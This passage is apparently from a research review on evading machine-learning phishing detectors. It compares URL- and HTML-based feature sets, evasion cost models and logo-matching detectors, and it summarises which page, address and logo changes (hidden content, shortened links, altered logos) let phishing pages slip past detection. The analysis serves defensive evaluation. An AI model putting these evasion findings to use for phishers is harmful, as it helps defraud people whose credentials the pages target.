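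When attackers changed the page, the HTML-only detector caught fewer phishing pages than the full detector in every row. The attack changes the HTML, and these detectors use nothing else. The largest drop was for the HTML-only neural network on δPhish, which went from catching 79% of phishing pages to 35%, while the full version still caught 93%. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the HTML-only logistic regressions as clearly defeated by these changes, though those detectors still caught 65% and 57% of the pages.

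When both the address and the page changed, the HTML-only detector caught more phishing pages than the full detector in three rows. The largest gain was with logistic regression on Zenodo, where the full detector caught 82% after one change, 95% after the other, and only 32% after both. Logistic regression adds up its evidence, so two changes that are each too small to matter can together bring a page's score below the threshold. Without the URL features, changing the address no longer affects the score. The gain for the random forest on δPhish was much smaller, 84% compared with 77%, and the false-alarm rate was six times as high.

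These averages don't show some large failures. The detection rate of the full random forest on Zenodo fell from 97% to 94% under the combined change. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attack did not affect this detector, because the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). But the standard deviation across the 50 runs was 17 points, compared with about 1 point without an attack. The forest probably caught nearly every altered page in most runs but missed a great many in a few. An operator deploys one trained model, not the average of 50, so even this detector carries some risk.

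### Changes that backfire

Some blind changes made phishing easier to catch. On δPhish, shortening the address raised the URL-only random forest's detection rate from 56% to 84%. On Zenodo, it raised the URL-only detection rate to 100% for all three algorithms.

Shortening a link changes many features at once, and not all in the phisher's favour. The extractor does not follow the link to its destination, so it uses the domain age and page rank of the shortening service, which is old and popular. But the use of a known shortening service is itself a feature, and is treated as a sign of phishing. Whether the phisher gains depends on how the detector weighs these features, which a phisher who can't query it can't know.

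Shortened links also resemble one another, because each has the same domain followed by a few random characters. A URL-only detector will therefore tend to flag nearly all of them or nearly none. The δPhish results fit that pattern, with an average of 84% and a standard deviation of 33 points across runs. A detector that flags every shortened link would also flag the legitimate ones, but the attack tests do not measure those false alarms.

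Changing the HTML can be just as risky for the attacker. In one of their later tests, Yuan and colleagues encoded the page's code so that the browser could still display it but the extractor could not read it. The HTML-only random forest trained on Zenodo then caught none of the pages, while the one trained on δPhish caught all of them. Deleting the HTML altogether gave the same two results, so the Zenodo forest evidently classifies an empty page as benign, while the δPhish forest classifies it as phishing.

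### Attackers inside the detector

Apruzzese and colleagues also simulated attackers who had broken into the detector and could edit its feature values. Few phishers would do this, but the results show which features each detector depends on.

The strongest of these attackers set 27 of the URL features, 20 of the HTML features, or both groups to their benign values, whether or not a real page could have that combination.

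| Random forest | No attack | URL features set to benign | HTML features set to benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, all 57 features | 97% | 7% | 92% |
| Zenodo, HTML only | 90% | 90% | 4% |
| δPhish, all 57 features | 95% | 88% | 0% |
| δPhish, HTML only | 95% | 95% | 0% |

On Zenodo, the full forest depended almost entirely on the URL, and removing the URL features moved the weakness to the HTML features. This gained 83 points against an attacker who controls the URL features and lost 88 points against one who controls the HTML features. On δPhish, the same removal gained only 7 points, because the full forest depended almost entirely on the HTML.

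A less powerful attacker could interfere with the feature extractor but had to produce values that a real page might have. To simulate this, the researchers worked out by hand how shortening a page's address should affect each feature. They expected it to change nine of the 22 HTML features as well, because links within the site would now seem to point outside it. The simulated change cut the HTML-only forest on Zenodo from 90% to 59%. But when the researchers shortened the addresses of real pages and ran the extractor, the same forest stayed at 90%.

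Attackers with more access did not always evade detection more often. On δPhish, the low-effort combined change to real pages cut the HTML-only forest's detection rate to 84%, while the combined attack through the feature extractor left it at 95%. Attackers with access to the extractor, like those without it, did not know how the model used its features, so they could change a value in a direction that did not help them.

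### HTML features that use the URL

HTML features can depend on the URL, as they did in the simulation. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) describes how the extractor computes each of the 22 HTML features. More than half require the page's own domain, either to decide whether links, forms, scripts and icons are internal or external, or to check whether the domain appears in the page's title or copyright notice. A detector that uses only these HTML features therefore still uses part of the URL.

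Yuan and colleagues found that small changes to a page's address can weaken a detector that uses only the HTML. They tried six kinds of change, such as adding, deleting or swapping a character. On Zenodo, the share of phishing pages caught by the HTML-only random forest fell from 90% to between 73% and 75%, and the share caught by the HTML-only neural network fell from 86% to about 50%. The full random forest caught between 98% and 100% of the same pages. On δPhish, the HTML-only detectors' results hardly changed.

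They attribute the drop to features that combine the two sources, such as whether the URL's brand name appears in the page title. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the path, which leaves the domain intact, lowered the detection rate just as much. The guarantee from feature removal did not hold on Zenodo because changing the URL also changed some of the remaining features.

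### How far a page's code can change

The low-effort page changes in the first study were mild because they targeted only one feature, the ratio of internal to external objects. Montaruli and colleagues tried to evade all the HTML features. They designed 14 new changes and combined them with ones from the first study. All of these changes preserve how the page looks and works.

Attackers can make such changes without altering what the victim sees because HTML usually offers several ways to produce the same page, and a feature detects only some of them. For instance, a feature might count elements hidden by one method and miss those hidden by another. Other changes exploit differences between the code that the extractor reads and the page that the browser finally builds.

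Montaruli and colleagues also gave the attacker more information. Their program submits an altered page, reads the detector's score, and uses it to choose further changes. Most changes have no further effect when repeated, so the program applies them only once to save queries. The attacks completely evaded the detectors from the original study within 30 queries.

Whether phishers can make those 30 queries depends on where the detector runs. Someone who spreads a link over social media doesn't know which detector each victim has. But Montaruli and colleagues point out that some detectors are online services that anyone can query, and that an attacker could otherwise practise on a substitute detector. Thirty queries also take far less effort than an earlier attack on Google's phishing filter, which required more than 24 hours of constant querying.

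A phisher might not need to query the detector. In later tests, Yuan and colleagues tried 24 new changes to real pages, again without using the detectors' answers as a guide. The most effective change added a large amount of hidden content. It cut the HTML-only random forest's detection rate from 95% to 0% on δPhish and from 90% to 3% on Zenodo. The full forest's rate fell to 4% on δPhish, but it still caught 96% on Zenodo because it could use the URL features. Against this attack on Zenodo, a defender who had removed those features would have lost nearly all detection for no benefit.

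These are the best results from many attempts. Most of the other changes had much less effect, and changing the page's background or font colour had none on the HTML-only forests. A phisher without knowledge of the detector would not know which change to choose. But phishers reuse page templates, so once one of them finds an effective change, others can copy it.

The same researchers also tested detectors they had not built, using a 2022 security competition that provided eight phishing detectors that read only HTML and ten phishing pages to disguise. The original low-effort change lowered the detectors' scores by an average of 3.4%. The hidden content lowered the average score of two detectors from about 0.9 to 0.02 and that of two more to about 0.5, but had almost no effect on the other four. Two other invisible changes, applied together, lowered the average scores of all eight detectors,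 four of them to below 0.5. The detectors have different weaknesses, so a change that defeats one may fail against another, but reading only HTML did not protect any of them.

### Reading a page's structure instead

More recent detectors replace the hand-made features with a model that learns from the page. SpecularNet, built by Song and colleagues, reads the domain name one character at a time and the HTML as a tree of nested elements. It ignores the page's text and attribute values, such as link targets. It also ignores the path, the part of the URL after the domain, and so doesn't rely on the length of the whole address. This removes only some of the features an attacker can easily change, because a phisher can still choose which domain name to register.

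The model compresses the tree and then reconstructs it. It is trained to reconstruct benign pages accurately and phishing pages badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests phishing. A second component learns to classify pages from the pattern of errors, and the final verdict averages the two results.

Song and colleagues trained SpecularNet on pages from 2021 and tested it on pages from 2023, half of them phishing. This is a harder test than a random split, in which the training and test pages come from the same period. SpecularNet was 93.9% accurate with the domain name and 90.1% without it. This 3.8-point loss is similar to the random forests' loss without URL features, although the measures differ. A version trained without domain names was 86.1% accurate on a separate test set that lacked some of them.

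Even with the domain name, accuracy fell to 81.3% on 6,000 websites collected in 2026, again half phishing and half benign, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate averaged almost 19%. Five years of change on the web reduced accuracy more than removing the domain name did.

SpecularNet's robustness varied with the dataset. Song and colleagues attacked it with simple and advanced HTML changes from the SpacePhish framework. On Zenodo, its score was 94.9 without an attack, 94.9 under the simple attack and 94.4 under the advanced one. On δPhish, it fell from 90.8 to 83.7 and then to 73.5. In the original SpacePhish study, an attacker who altered the page and knew the extractor's cut-offs reduced the HTML-only random forest to 71% on Zenodo and 80% on δPhish. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained on different data, but SpecularNet has a clear advantage only on Zenodo.

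Song and colleagues argue that a page's structure is inherently hard to manipulate without spoiling its appearance. The attacks on HTML features make that doubtful, since hidden elements add branches to the HTML tree while the victim sees the same page. SpecularNet never reads text or link targets, so it is immune to changes that affect only those. But the mild link changes in the original framework are a weak test of whether it also resists large amounts of hidden structure.

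### What ignoring the URL buys

Ignoring the URL improves detection when phishers disguise the address but leave the page's code alone, provided that the disguise would have fooled the full detector. The clearest case is logistic regression on δPhish, which detects 78% of these attacks without the URL and 47% with it. Ignoring the URL can also help a simple model when phishers change both the address and the code. It does little for a random forest that already resists a shortened address, and it lowers detection when phishers concentrate on the HTML.

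The result is evidence against this particular choice of features, but weaker evidence against feature removal in general. Apruzzese and colleagues grouped the features by where they come from, not by how hard they are to change. Removing the URL group therefore discards some of the features that are hardest to fake, such as domain age, page rank and the length of the domain's registration, and keeps the HTML features, most of which phishers can rewrite.

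Keeping those harder features alongside the rest does not by itself protect a detector. The attacker inside the detector set 27 URL features to benign values and left domain age, page rank and registration length unchanged. The full random forest on Zenodo still fell to 7%, because it had learned to rely on the features that were easy to change. A fairer test of feature removal would train a detector without those 27 features, so that it had to learn from the harder ones, but none of the study's three feature sets is built this way.

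## Do signals that are slow or costly to fake, such as domain age, make evasion more expensive?

Features that are slow to change make evasion more expensive only if the detector does not also rely on features that are cheap to change. Allagan and colleagues grouped a phishing detector's features by how long a phisher would need to change them. Reducing the detector's 30 features to eight, most of them slow to change, left the typical cost of evasion the same because one of the eight was still cheap to change. Their cost figures also assume that a phisher has to build up a domain's age and reputation, but some phishers get both by hacking an established site or opening an account with a free hosting service.

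### A price for each change

The study uses a public dataset of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing. Each site has 30 features, each coded −1 if it looks like phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it looks legitimate. (The SpacePhish extractor uses the opposite signs.) Allagan and colleagues trained logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of gradient-boosted trees, one of them XGBoost, on three quarters of the sites. On the remaining quarter, the models were between 92.7% and 96.5% accurate and caught between 90.0% and 95.3% of the phishing sites.

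The simulated attacker edits feature values, and each edit requires a set amount of effort. One unit of effort stands for a change that a phisher can complete within a day, and four units for a change that takes several weeks.

| Feature group | Examples | Cost of one step (−1 to 0, or 0 to +1) | Cost from −1 to +1 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where links point, certificate state | 1 | 2 | Hours to days |
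| Semi-domain | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, web traffic, DNS record | 4 | 8 | Weeks to months |

A site needs a TLS certificate to offer an encrypted HTTPS connection. Allagan and colleagues class certificate state as a surface feature because anyone can get a free certificate and install it within a day.

They also tested a strict schedule, which represents a campaign too short to build a fully legitimate record. Under this schedule, the attacker can still use four units to raise an infrastructure feature from −1 to 0, but can never raise it to +1. Under both schedules, the attacker can use at most 18 units and can only move features towards +1.

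The units measure difficulty, not money or days. Several weeks is far more than four times as long as one day, so the scale probably understates how much harder slow changes are for a phisher in a hurry.

### Finding the cheapest evasion

The minimal evasion cost (MEC) of a phishing page is the least an attacker must spend to make the detector label it legitimate:

MEC(x) = min { C(x → x′) : f(x′) = legitimate }

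Here x is the page's list of feature values, x′ is an altered list, C is the total cost of the edits and f is the detector. If no altered list within the budget gets past the detector, the cost is infinite.

Allagan and colleagues calculate the cost of the cheapest evasion with a shortest-path method called uniform-cost search. They represent each possible list of values as a point in a network and each edit as a link with a cost. The search visits the points in order of the total cost of reaching them, so the first one that the detector labels legitimate must be the cheapest.

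In an invented example, a detector scores a page as twice its certificate value plus its link value plus four times its domain-age value, and flags the page unless the score is above zero. A phishing page starts with a bad certificate, bad links and a neutral domain age.

| Units spent | Certificate | Links | Domain age | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | Flagged |
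| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Flagged |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Flagged |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flagged |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | Flagged |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | Passed |

The minimal evasion cost is 2 units. Raising the domain age to +1 would also let the page evade detection, but it costs 4 units, so the search stops before reaching it.

Suppose the defender now removes the link feature and leaves the other weights unchanged. The total starts at −2, and a better certificate still raises it to +2, so evasion still costs two units and the removal gains nothing. If the defender also removes the certificate, the other cheap feature, only domain age remains. The attacker must then raise it to +1, which doubles the cost to four units under the base schedule and is impossible under the strict one.

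### All 30 features

Allagan and colleagues ran the search on 300 phishing pages that all four models had caught. With all 30 features, the median evasion cost was 2 for every model under both schedules, and the attacker could get every page past every model within the budget. For the three models with published figures at each budget, two units were enough for 72% to 78% of pages to evade detection, and four units were enough for at least 97%. XGBoost made fewer than half as many errors as logistic regression on clean data, but its median evasion cost was the same.

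The attacker mostly edited a few features. Under the base schedule, the three most-edited features received 82% of all edits against XGBoost, 84% against the random forest, 89% against the other gradient-boosted model and 96% against logistic regression. Under the strict schedule, their share ranged from 78% to 98%. Against the other gradient-boosted model, the three features were where the page's links point, the state of its certificate, and where its forms send what the victim types.

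The exact search needs the detector's verdict on every altered page it considers, which few phishers could obtain. Allagan and colleagues so also simulated attackers with a limited number of queries, who took the most promising step each time. Against attackers limited to only 50 queries, the detector caught at most eight percentage points more of the pages after two units than it did under the exact search.

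They describe their simulated attacker as weaker than a real phisher, who could also add benign-looking content or exploit flaws in the feature extractor. But the simulated attacker is stronger in another respect, because it changes feature values directly and avoids the side effects of editing a real page.

### Eight mostly slow features

The next table compares the full feature set with eight mostly infrastructure-related features and with seven that describe only the page's surface. The last column gives the share of detected pages that no attacker could get past the detector within the budget.

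| Model | Accuracy, all 30 features | Accuracy, 8 mostly slow features | Accuracy, 7 surface features | Impossible to evade, 8 features, strict schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 86.9% | 86.2% | 0% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 90.0% | 87.1% | 18% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 17% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 90.4% | 86.9% | 19% |

Moving to the eight features raised XGBoost's error rate from 3.5% to 9.6% and barely improved robustness under the base schedule. The median evasion cost stayed at 2 for all four models, and the share of pages that XGBoost still caught, averaged over budgets from 0 to 18 units, rose only from 9.2% to 9.6%. The eight features included the certificate state, which the attacker changed first in at least 97% of successful evasions.

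The strict schedule made the three tree-based models more robust. With all 30 features, the attacker could evade them on every page. With the eight features, evasion became impossible on 17% to 19% of pages, and XGBoost's average across budgets rose from 9.1% to 25.1%. The gain came from pages whose certificate already looked legitimate and which the models had flagged for other reasons, so the attacker had no low-cost improvement left. On the pages where evasion was still possible, its median cost remained 2.

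Logistic regression gained no such pages, possibly because the attacker can still raise infrastructure features to neutral values under the strict schedule. Each increase changes the logistic regression score in proportion to the size of the increase, while a decision tree's output often changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off.

Dropping the slow features and keeping only the surface ones reduced both accuracy and robustness. The surface-only set had the lowest accuracy for every model and a median evasion cost of 1, and fewer than 5% of pages were still detected after two units.

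These accuracy figures come from a fixed score threshold of 0.5 and a test set that is 44% phishing. They do not show how much the detection rate would drop with each smaller feature set at the same false-alarm rate.

### The cost-floor proposition

Allagan and colleagues explain the similar medians with a "cost floor". Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest single change available to the attacker. If a share α of the phishing pages a detector catches would get through after one change at that cost, then at least that share of them have an evasion cost of c_min or less. If α is at least one half, the median evasion cost is also c_min or less.

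A page's minimal evasion cost is the lowest cost of any successful alteration, so it is at most c_min for any page that gets through after one change costing c_min. By assumption, such pages make up at least a share α of those caught. If they make up half or more, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c_min.

The proof uses no facts about websites or learning algorithms, and its assumption is very close to its conclusion. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that it is elementary and base their argument on the measured size of α. They report 62% for the surface-only set, which explains its median of 1, and 31% for the full set under the base schedule. The proposition then implies that 31% of pages in the full set cost one unit to evade, but the median of 2 is a separate measurement that the proposition does not imply.

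For the eight-feature set, they report an α of 28% under the base schedule and 15% under the strict one. These should match for a given model and set of pages, because only a surface change costs one unit and both schedules assign surface changes the same costs. The two figures presumably come from different models or samples.

Because α depends on the classifier, the proof does not support Allagan and colleagues' conclusion that no classifier can do better unless the defender changes the features or the attacker's costs. A model that receives all 30 features but gives the surface ones zero weight has an α of 0, with features and costs unchanged. Allagan and colleagues trained all four models purely for accuracy, so the matching medians are good evidence that ordinary training leads different models to the same weakness, but little evidence about a model trained to resist evasion.

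### Cheap features or influential ones?

The researchers assigned the costs themselves, so they tested how much the results depended on them. Halving or doubling the cost of the semi-domain or infrastructure features left the median at 2 for the gradient-boosted model with all 30 features. So did 50 rounds of random changes of up to 20% to each cost. The exact costs evidently matter little as long as changing surface features remains the easiest way to evade the detector.

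When Allagan and colleagues multiplied the costs of changing surface features by two, three and four, the median cost rose to 4, 6 and 8. At four times the original cost, a step in a surface feature costs as much as a step in domain age and more than a step in a semi-domain feature. Yet the same three surface features remained the most edited, with 82% of all edits. The model relied on them so heavily that changing them was still the lowest-cost way for the attacker to reverse its classification.

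This qualifies the study's main claim, that robustness depends on the cost of changing features and not on the model. The cost of evasion is the cost of each change multiplied by the number of changes needed, and that number depends on the model. A feature that is slow to change protects against evasion only if a bad value in it can outweigh good values in features that are cheap to change.

### Removing every cheap feature

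In all six feature sets that Allagan and colleagues define, the cheapest change costs one or two units. They conclude that a defender must remove all the dominant cheap changes to gain much robustness, but this benefit is an inference because they did not train a detector with all of those changes removed.

Part of that inference is certain, because an attacker must change at least one feature that a detector reads in order to evade it. If every change to those features costs at least c, so does every evasion. Under the base schedule, evading a detector with no surface features would cost at least three units on every page it catches.

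The typical evasion cost might not rise much above three units. Allagan and colleagues reclassified the certificate state as a semi-domain feature, which raised the cost of each step from one unit to three. If improving the certificate had been the only way past the eight-feature detector, its median evasion cost would have tripled from 2 to 6. It rose only to 3, so many pages must have had another way past the detector that cost at most three units, probably a single step in one of the semi-domain features.

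A rise from two units to three could still matter. On the study's time scale, it means evasion requires a change that takes days or weeks instead of changes that take hours or days, and most phishing campaigns end within three days. But a phisher can prepare before a campaign starts, for example by buying a batch of domains and leaving some to age while using the others. A feature that takes weeks to change may therefore require very little work.

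The loss of accuracy on clean data is also unknown. The eight-feature detectors reached 87% to 90% accuracy with the certificate state included, and the attack results suggest that they relied on it heavily. Without it, they would probably be even less accurate. A proper test would remove all the surface features, retrain the models, and report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and the new evasion costs.

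### The web of 2015

Mohammad and McCluskey released the *Phishing Websites* dataset in March 2015. Its pages came mainly from PhishTank, a similar archive called MillerSmiles, and Google searches. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's features leave out signals newer detectors use, such as visual similarity to a brand's real page and public logs of newly issued certificates.

Certificates have changed the most. *Identifying the Phishing Websites Using the Patterns of TLS Certificates* cites figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, that put the share of phishing sites using HTTPS at less than 2% in 2015 and 74% in 2019. A missing certificate was strong evidence of phishing when Mohammad and McCluskey released their data, but it is much weaker evidence now.

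A detector trained on recent pages would therefore probably rely less on the certificate, and the weak point in the eight-feature set might disappear or move to another feature that is easy to fake. Removing the certificate would reduce accuracy less today than it would have in 2015, so the old data is a poor guide to how much accuracy a defender would lose now.

The price of two units for a full certificate upgrade may also be too low. Mohammad, Thabtah and McCluskey (2015) explain in *Phishing Websites Dataset* that they collected the data with their own tool and extraction rules. Their certificate feature depends on the certificate's issuer and age as well as the use of HTTPS, so a new, free certificate might not count as fully legitimate. However, the repricing test showed that a higher price would raise the median only modestly for the eight-feature set and not at all for the full set.

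### Building a reputation or borrowing one

Domain age is slow or costly to fake only if the phisher starts with a new domain. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, distinguishes phishing on such domains from phishing on hacked websites and on legitimate services that give customers a subdomain. A subdomain service, like the hacked sites in δPhish, immediately gives the phisher the age of someone else's domain.

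Attackers appear to register most phishing domains themselves. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) analysed 690,502 phishing domains reported between July 2021 and October 2024 and classed 66.1% as maliciously registered. Interisle, a consulting group that tracks domain abuse, puts the share at 77% in *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025). *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) gives about three quarters for recent years.

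Attackers can buy these domains cheaply and in large numbers. Lim and colleagues found several popular domain endings, such as .top and .shop, on sale for about a dollar a name, and Interisle traced 37% of phishing domains to bulk registration services. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), which looks beyond phishing, reports that 10% of the nearly 85 million domains newly registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com were on blocklists for malicious activity by mid-May 2026.

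Domain age should help against much of today's phishing, because the median maliciously registered domain in Lim and colleagues' data reached a blocklist 16.3 days after registration. The average was 206 days, however, so a minority were much older. The median also varied greatly by target, from 1.4 days for domains impersonating the US Postal Service to 440 days for those impersonating Microsoft. Many of the Microsoft domains were thus more than a year old when they were listed, which could mean that phishers used old domains or that blocklists were slow to catch new ones.

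The remaining quarter to a third of phishing domains are counted as compromised, meaning legitimate but hacked. Lim and colleagues, like Strutt and Piscitello, put a domain in this group if they do not find it to be maliciously registered. In the data of Lim and colleagues, the median "compromised" domain was only 86 days old when a blocklist caught it, which is young for an established website, and 30,672 of these domains used the .top ending that phishers favour. Many were probably new malicious registrations that the method missed, so the true share of hacked sites may be lower than reported.

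Phishing pages on free hosting, however, hardly show up in counts of domains. Lim and colleagues removed names that appear on a list of the million most popular domains, partly to exclude hosting platforms and website builders. Even if they had kept these names, a platform with thousands of phishing pages would have counted as one domain. The Weebly page described earlier used free hosting, so its owner gained the age of Weebly's domain just by opening an account.

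There is less evidence on phishers who buy old domains. Lim and colleagues looked up 1,000 of the maliciously registered domains in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. They found no history for 72.3% of them, and the rest redirected to error pages or carried malicious content, which suggests that few had been respectable sites before. But they identify malicious registrations by brand names, misspellings of brands, random-looking names and bulk purchases. If a phisher bought the expired domain of a local business, it would show none of these signs, and they would class it as compromised.

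Allagan and colleagues assign a separate cost of up to eight units to improving each of four features: domain age, web traffic, DNS record and page rank. But a phisher who puts the page on a hacked site or a hosting platform can improve several of them at once. This undermines the cost schedules more than any error in the individual costs. The strict schedule, which assumes that infrastructure features can never become fully legitimate, does not apply to these phishers, and the finding that evasion was impossible for 17% to 19% of pages depends on that schedule.

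Using a hacked site or a hosting platform has drawbacks for the phisher. Hacking a site takes skill or money, and the owner may notice. A hosting platform can delete the account, and the page's address contains the platform's name instead of an imitation of the victim's bank. But none of these drawbacks involves the weeks of waiting that the schedules assume. For a page on a hosting platform, the subdomain's age would be a more useful signal than the domain's age, since the phisher inherits only the domain's age.

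## Is what the victim must see harder for a phisher to change?

A phisher who uses a hacked site or a free hosting platform gets an established domain, but not the domain of the bank that the page imitates. Brand-matching detectors work out which brand a page imitates, look up that brand's real domains, and flag the page if it is on any other domain. The phisher can't easily evade them by changing the page's appearance, because a page that doesn't look like the bank's site is unlikely to fool the bank's customers.

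The weakness in this argument is that people recognise brands more flexibly than detectors do. A phisher can sharply reduce detection by slightly altering a logo's pixels or making the logo appear a few seconds late, and user studies suggest that many people would still trust the page.

### From a logo to a verdict

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Phishpedia*, describe a detector that later studies often use as a baseline. It works in four steps:

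1. A browser in an isolated environment opens the page and takes a screenshot.
2. An object-detection network draws boxes around likely logos and picks the one it is most confident about.
3. A second network turns that logo into a list of 2,048 numbers and compares it with stored logos from 181 brands. If the similarity to a stored logo exceeds 0.83 (identical logos score 1), the detector assigns the page to that brand.
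4. The detector flags the page if its domain is not one of the brand's real domains.

If no stored logo is similar enough to the one on the page, Phishpedia classifies the page as benign. It doesn't use the HTML features or the length and wording of the address, so it is a form of feature removal.

Lin and colleagues tested Phishpedia on 29,496 phishing pages and 29,951 benign ones. It caught 87.1% of the phishing pages, and 98.2% of the pages it flagged were phishing, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the benign pages. In a sample of 5,000 phishing pages, they found only 70 without a logo. They argue that such pages would rarely succeed, since victims might not know which password to enter.

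Later data suggest that the logo is less essential. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) found no logo on 11% of 19,131 phishing pages, although it kept at most three pages from each group of similar ones, which gives unusual designs extra weight. *PhishGen* (2026) found that phishing kits, ready-made packages for setting up phishing pages, reproduced the brand's logo in 42.2% of cases and its text in 90.6%. A phisher has to convey the brand somehow, but text may be enough. *KnowPhish* (2024) notes that image matching fails completely on pages that name the brand only in text.

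A logo also doesn't prove imitation, since many legitimate sites show Facebook's logo on a login button. PhishIntention, a successor to Phishpedia, therefore also checks whether the page asks for credentials such as a password. *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, reports that PhishIntention raised 139 false alarms in a search for new phishing pages. The best earlier detector raised 1,033 and found a similar number of real phishing pages.

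### Comparing a page's code with its appearance

*DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) shows more directly what a defender gains by relying on appearance. It presents an older detector, the system behind the δPhish dataset, which looks for phishing pages on hacked websites by comparing each page with the site's home page. A fake bank login, for instance, should look out of place on a florist's website.

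One classifier compares the HTML of the two pages using 11 features. Most of these measure overlap, such as the number of links the pages share divided by the number of distinct links across both. If each page has three links and the pages have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. A second classifier compares the colours and edges in screenshots of the two pages.

On clean data, the HTML classifier caught more than 97% of phishing pages with a false-alarm rate below 0.5%, while the visual classifier caught just over 80% with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

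Corona and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew the HTML classifier's weights and could set its features to any value. In this feature-space attack, changing one feature was enough to evade the classifier, but some of the changes might not be practical. Matching all the home page's links, for example, could mean deleting links that the scam needs. They did not attack the visual classifier, because they assumed that changing the page's appearance would make victims suspicious. Their results show how useful the visual classifier is if that assumption holds, but do not test the assumption.

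### Three ways to combine the classifiers

Each classifier gives the page a score, s₁ for the HTML and s₂ for the appearance, and a higher score means that the page is more likely to be phishing. Corona and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores:

- The maximum rule uses whichever score is higher, g = max(s₁, s₂), so an attacker has to lower both.
- In trained fusion, a third classifier learns from clean data how to combine the two scores.
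- In adversarial fusion, this third classifier also learns from simulated attacks, in which the visual score stays the same and a random number replaces the HTML score. The researchers set the share of simulated attacks to 30%.

Suppose a phishing page scores 0.9 on HTML and 0.7 on appearance, and the threshold is 0.6. An attacker then lowers the HTML score to 0.1. A detector that uses the higher of the two scores still flags the page, because the maximum falls only from 0.9 to 0.7. A weighted average that counts the HTML score four times as much as the visual one falls from 0.86 to 0.22, and the page gets through. But the maximum rule would also flag an unusual-looking legitimate page that scored 0.1 on HTML and 0.65 on appearance, while the weighted average would pass it.

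The table shows how the detection rate changes at a 1% false-alarm rate as the attacker alters more HTML features.

| Detector | No attack | As the attacker changes HTML features |
|---|---|---|
| HTML classifier | Over 97% | Evaded after one change |
| Visual classifier | Over 80% | Unaffected |
| Trained fusion | Similar to the HTML classifier | Falls sharply after the first few changes |
| Maximum rule | Similar to the HTML classifier | Stays above 70% |
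| Adversarial fusion | Slightly lower | Stays above 70%, and beats the maximum rule after one change |

Trained fusion fails because the HTML score predicts better on clean data, so the third classifier learns to depend on it. The maximum rule avoids this and loses little accuracy on clean data. Once the attacker has lowered the HTML score, however, the rule can do no better than the visual classifier alone, and probably does slightly worse because its threshold has to allow for false alarms from both classifiers. This agrees with the earlier proof that, when every attacker adapts, changeable features cannot improve on the best detector without them. The combination is still attractive because it catches nearly all the attackers who don't adapt and most of those who change only the HTML.

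### Real phishing pages and outdated logos

Brand-matching detectors did worse when other researchers tested them on real phishing pages. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They measured false alarms on 2,500 monthly snapshots of 100 popular websites. The table below includes VisualPhishNet, which compares whole screenshots instead of logos.

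| Detector | Detection rate, known brands | Detection rate, all brands | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 88% | 70% | 16% |
| PhishIntention | 66% | 53% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 41% | 41% | 14% |

These detection rates are for detectors with an updated set of reference images. With the older set, Phishpedia caught only 74% of pages imitating known brands. Adding 103 logo images to the existing 3,064 raised this to 88%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from missing versions of logos. The false-alarm rates are rougher estimates, because a detector that misjudges a site in one month is likely to misjudge it in the next.

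The researchers also inspected 1,000 phishing pages that Phishpedia had missed. On 24.5% of them, it had found a logo that looked right to a person but usually scored slightly below the threshold. Another 19.4% had outdated logos, 15.7% had a changed logo background, and 8.8% had no logo. Ji and colleagues treat these as evasion strategies, but some are probably accidental, since a phisher with an old copy of a bank's page could evade the detector without knowing it exists.

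### Logos altered on purpose

To measure the effect of individual changes, Ji and colleagues altered the logos on pages from 110 brands and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. The table shows the share of these pages that each detector flagged.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| Rotated | 66% | 23% |
| Subtle pixel changes | 59% | 21% |
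| Upper or lower case changed | 36% | 11% |
| Different font | 35% | 13% |
| Blurred | 32% | 9% |
| Different colours | 18% | 12% |
| Removed | 11% | 1% |

Crude changes did far more damage than subtle ones. Both detectors also missed many unchanged pages, partly because the domain check accepted some lookalike addresses that had the brand's exact name with a different ending. PhishIntention also passes any page on which it finds no request for credentials, and some of the test pages were brands' main pages.

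Subtle changes can be more effective when an attacker designs them for a particular model. Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, trained a network to make small pixel changes that lower a logo-recognition model's confidence. They set the detectors to a 0.1% false-alarm rate. When the attacker had trained against the same model that the detector used, up to 95% of the altered logos went unrecognised. Against models the attacker had not trained on, the most effective version still got at least 42% through. The lowest rate was for Phishpedia's logo-matching method, and a defence its designers had added against such attacks made little difference.

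Retraining one model on altered logos reduced the share that got past it from over 80% to under 20%. But when Lee and colleagues trained a new attack against the retrained model, between 60% and 90% of the new altered logos got through. The rate was lowest when altered logos made up 70% of the training set.

### What people notice

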